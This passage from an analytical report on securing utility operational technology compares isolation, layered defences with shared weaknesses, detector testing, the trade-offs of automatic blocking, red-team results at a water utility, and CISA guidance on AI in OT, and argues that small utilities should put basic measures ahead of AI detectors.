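Isolation is less drastic than manual operation because the PLCs can keep running, but it is still hard to do. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that it will break business processes and that staff will have to handle manually whatever normally passes between the plant and the office. Some dependencies are easy to overlook. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* mentions the office servers that check logins, synchronise clocks and store backups. It advises utilities to find and remove such dependencies, test the plan and keep a paper copy.

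A detector that runs in the vendor's cloud would stop working on the first day of isolation, just when an attack was most likely. One that runs on site would keep working, but without updates. An operator who expects to need the detector in a crisis should therefore test it while disconnected from outside networks.

### When layers fail together

Layers of defence can add much less protection when one cause defeats them all. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks. But if a fifth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a stolen administrator's account, that shared cause alone lets through 0.2 × 10% = 2% of attacks. The other misses add only about 0.08³, or 0.05%, so about twenty times as many attacks get through as when the misses are independent.

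The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Defence | Attacks that get past every layer |
|---|---:|
| Three independent layers | 0.10% |
| Three layers, a fifth of misses shared | 2.05% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same shared cause | 2.00% |
| The same three layers, each missing half as many attacks | 1.01% |
| The same three layers, plus a fourth that shares no cause with them | 0.21% |

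Buying another product with the same weakness barely reduces missed attacks, but adding a separate layer, even a mediocre one, cuts them by about nine-tenths. That is a larger reduction than making all three existing layers twice as good would achieve.

The one-fifth share is invented, and for some attacks the true share is far higher. In the tank, the detector, the alarm on the operator's screen and the PLC's own shut-off may all use the same level sensor. An attacker who falsifies that sensor defeats all three, so they are effectively one layer. Attackers also look for shared weaknesses, whereas ordinary equipment faults hit them only by chance.

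Chemical plants already use layers-of-protection analysis to check whether they have enough independent safeguards against an accident. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and Stolworthy, 2025) examines how to include cyberattacks in this and similar methods. A simple version is to list the sensor, network, login system, power supply, vendor and staff that each layer depends on, and look for anything that more than one layer shares. The list should also include the security software, which can itself fail, as it did in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

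### How to notice a silent detector

CISA (2023) describes a test in which its staff broke into a large organisation with mature security and went unnoticed throughout, even when they tried to trigger a response.

Operators can check whether their detector still works by running test attacks, for example by connecting an unfamiliar laptop to the OT network during a maintenance period. The test should cover every step from the network traffic to the person who is supposed to react. Replaying a recorded attack directly into the detector is safer for the plant but wouldn't reveal a disconnected cable between the network and the detector.

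A single test attack cannot reliably show whether a detector is working properly. If a fault has cut the detector's recall from 90% to 50%, one test attack would still set off an alarm half the time. Five different test attacks would all set off alarms only 3% of the time, but even a healthy detector would miss at least one of the five 41% of the time. Staff should therefore track the results over months and not read much into one miss.

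Planted test attacks reveal when a detector is broken, disconnected or ignored, but not when an attacker is evading it. Frequent tests also make it easier for staff to dismiss a real alarm as another test, so somebody has to check each alarm against a test schedule kept off the network.

Comparing the detector with a simple rule can catch some of what test attacks miss. The rule might list the computers that may reprogram each PLC, or check that the water flowing into a tank matches the rise in its level. If something violates the rule and the detector raises no alert, someone should find out why. The rule needs its own source of data, because a failed network connection could otherwise cut off data to both. Counting incoming messages is an even simpler check. If the control room requests a reading every second, the detector should receive 86,400 requests a day, and a count of zero means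 that the requests are not reaching it.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends similar checks for AI in general. Operators should record the software's inputs and outputs, watch for unusual output, and decide in advance when to switch back to a system without AI. For example, an operator might decide that if a detector raises no alarms in five test attacks, staff will return to fixed rules and more frequent rounds until the vendor corrects the fault.

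### When automatic blocking can stop a plant

Whether automatic blocking is worthwhile depends on how often it goes wrong and how bad an attack would be. Suppose a detector wrongly blocks one command a week, and one wrong block in five stops the plant for four hours. Over ten years, that makes 104 stoppages and about 17 days of downtime. Suppose also that the plant would otherwise suffer one attack in that time, with a 30-day outage, and that blocking has an 80% chance of preventing it. Blocking then prevents 24 days of downtime on average, which is more than it causes. If the outage would last only five days, blocking prevents four days on average and is not worthwhile.

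These invented numbers leave out blocks that an attacker causes on purpose. An attacker who learns what triggers a block can use the detector to stop the plant.

The danger also depends on what the software blocks. Disconnecting an office computer rarely affects the process. Refusing a new PLC program is fairly safe, because the old program keeps running while an engineer checks the change. Blocking a command to start a cooling pump could damage equipment within minutes. Stopping a pump is safe when a tank is overfull but not when a town needs the pressure, so shutting down whenever something looks odd would be a bad general rule.

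Equipment that blocks traffic has to sit in its path, so engineers also have to choose whether it lets everything or nothing through when it fails. In the first case the plant loses protection but not control, while in the second the control room can't reach the PLCs.

CISA advises operators to limit AI's control over equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Some dangers develop too fast to wait for human approval. A relief valve handles these better than a person or a detector because it reacts immediately and only to the actual pressure.

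### Evidence from staged attacks and exercises

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two staged attacks that used nearly the same methods against a government organisation and a water utility, both of which had asked for the test. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the government organisation's EDR raised low- and medium-severity alerts, but staff didn't respond. Thousands of false alarms, some rated as more severe, had buried the real ones. The effect was much the same as if an attacker had deliberately flooded the staff with alarms.

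At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Security staff disconnected their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The testers then asked insiders for a computer so that they could continue as if they had not been detected. From there they reached important business systems and cloud accounts, and got as far as a computer in the buffer zone between the office and OT networks, where staff detected them again and cut them off.

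The word "passes" in the headline is therefore generous. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that the testers eventually took full control of the network at both organisations and could read the cloud email of every employee at the utility. Some passwords were stored as readable text. But the utility kept the testers out of its control network with a zone boundary that people were watching.

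WaterISAC credits the utility's success to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, not to a bigger budget. That is plausible, but a comparison of two organisations can't prove it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether either organisation's security software used AI.

GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American power grid, tests emergency plans more than detection. The grid's security information centre runs it every two years. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023. An official quoted by SecurityWeek said the number of small and medium-sized participants rose by 70%. The scenario combined a sporting event, a heat wave and attacks on grid equipment using drones and other weapons, according to Developments Today's *War-Gaming the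 Grid's Worst Day*.

Findings from earlier GridEx rounds are a better guide to performance than attendance is, and they point to communications as a weak spot. HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* reports that participants in 2021 found strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". After the 2023 exercise, the organisers recommended looking for better ways to send critical data between control centres, according to the American Public Power Association. This matters for a plan that relies on manual operation, because workers at scattered sites have to coordinate by phone or radio.

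Small utilities can run a shorter version. MRO's *GridEx VIII New Tools More Players and Options for Every Sized Utility* describes a ready-made package with one cyber and one physical scenario, and each utility picks the events that suit it. This makes the exercise manageable, but it also lets a utility skip the events it would handle worst. A utility that relies on a detector could add an event in which the detector has been disconnected for two days and nobody has told the staff.

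### Government principles and the Carnegie proposals

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, jointly published the CISA document cited above, which gives voluntary advice on AI in OT. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

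Under the second principle, the one most likely to save money, operators should first check whether an established technology would do the job. If they buy AI, they should ask whether it runs on site without a constant internet connection, insist on being able to turn off the AI features, and require the vendor to report signs that the AI is producing bad recommendations. They should send data out of the plant without giving the AI system permanent inbound access.

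The agencies are unusually firm about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and suggest training people to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

The advice is weaker on numbers. It rightly tells operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones, but sets no limit on how many false alarms are acceptable. In a worked example, the requirement is that erroneous alarms be "rare", which is left undefined. The document also recommends continually updating models with new plant data, which would give an intruder more chances to poison them unless someone checks the data first. Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell detection products, contributed to the document, though its caution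 about AI suggests that they did not dictate it.

In the Carnegie paper of December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues focus mainly on timing. They want governments and companies to build in resilience now, using practices that have made earlier technologies safer, because changing course later could be prohibitively expensive. They argue that current investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost. Their precedent is the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have faced a stream of attacks through it ever since.

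The water attacks of 2026 support the comparison, since attackers used connections installed for convenience. The argument is stronger for AI that runs equipment than for a detector that only monitors, because an operator can unplug the detector without changing the process. But unplugging it is harder if the operator has cut the night shift because of the detector.

### AI detection or basic measures first

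Lee, the head of Dragos, argues that monitoring should come first. One reason is that without records, a plant's operators often can't tell whether an attack, a fault or a mistake caused an outage. Another is that some intruders are already inside, and closing the way they got in doesn't remove them. Lee describes a group called KAMACITE that spent months mapping how control systems work across US infrastructure.

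The speed of AI attacks is another argument for detection. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, claims that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover. If so, few operators could install a fix before an attack. But that speed is at least as good an argument for float switches and spare controllers, which don't depend on anyone noticing the attack within 15 minutes.

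Basic measures matter because many small utilities lack them. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* cites a US intelligence warning that far too many have outdated software, poor passwords and control systems open to the internet. None of CISA's five primary mitigations requires a detector.

The imaginary small utility from the previous section, where an attacker has a 10% chance of reaching the controls each year, illustrates the difference. The effects of spending shown in the table are also invented.

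| Small utility's spending | Expected customer-days lost per year |
|---|---:|
| Nothing new | 950 |
| Better detection, which stops half of attacks | 500 |
| Basic measures, which cut the chance of access to 2% | 190 |
| Both | 100 |

To match the basic measures, the detector would have to lead to a successful response in 81% of attacks, including those at three in the morning, when a small town rarely has anyone on duty. Once those measures are in place, better detection still helps, but it saves only 90 customer-days a year instead of the 450 it would save without them.

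A large operator can benefit more from detection than from further basic measures. It has usually dealt with exposed controllers and default passwords already, and it has staff to answer alarms. Attackers are then more likely to get in with a stolen account or through a trusted supplier, which basic measures stop less reliably. At the large Polish heat plant, the attackers already had administrators' accounts, and EDR stopped their data-destroying program.

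The two kinds of spending also overlap. A utility can't remove a modem it doesn't know about, and monitoring equipment is good at finding unknown devices. A small utility might get much of this benefit by borrowing the equipment for a week, which would cost far less than running a detector all year.

On this evidence, a small utility should remove its internet exposure, change its passwords, fit physical limits to its most dangerous equipment and practise running its systems by hand before it pays for an AI detector. It could then add a few fixed detection rules, ideally with a shared team to respond to the alarms. A large operator has good reason to pay for learned detection, provided it doesn't rely on that detection to prevent the worst outcomes.

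Outside help could make the order easier to follow. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (2025) describes how US states can work with utilities and get technical assistance from national laboratories. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, recommended in a report setting minimum levels of service that critical infrastructure must be able to deliver. A regulator could combine the two ideas by asking a utility to show, in a drill, that it can deliver that minimum with its detector switched off.
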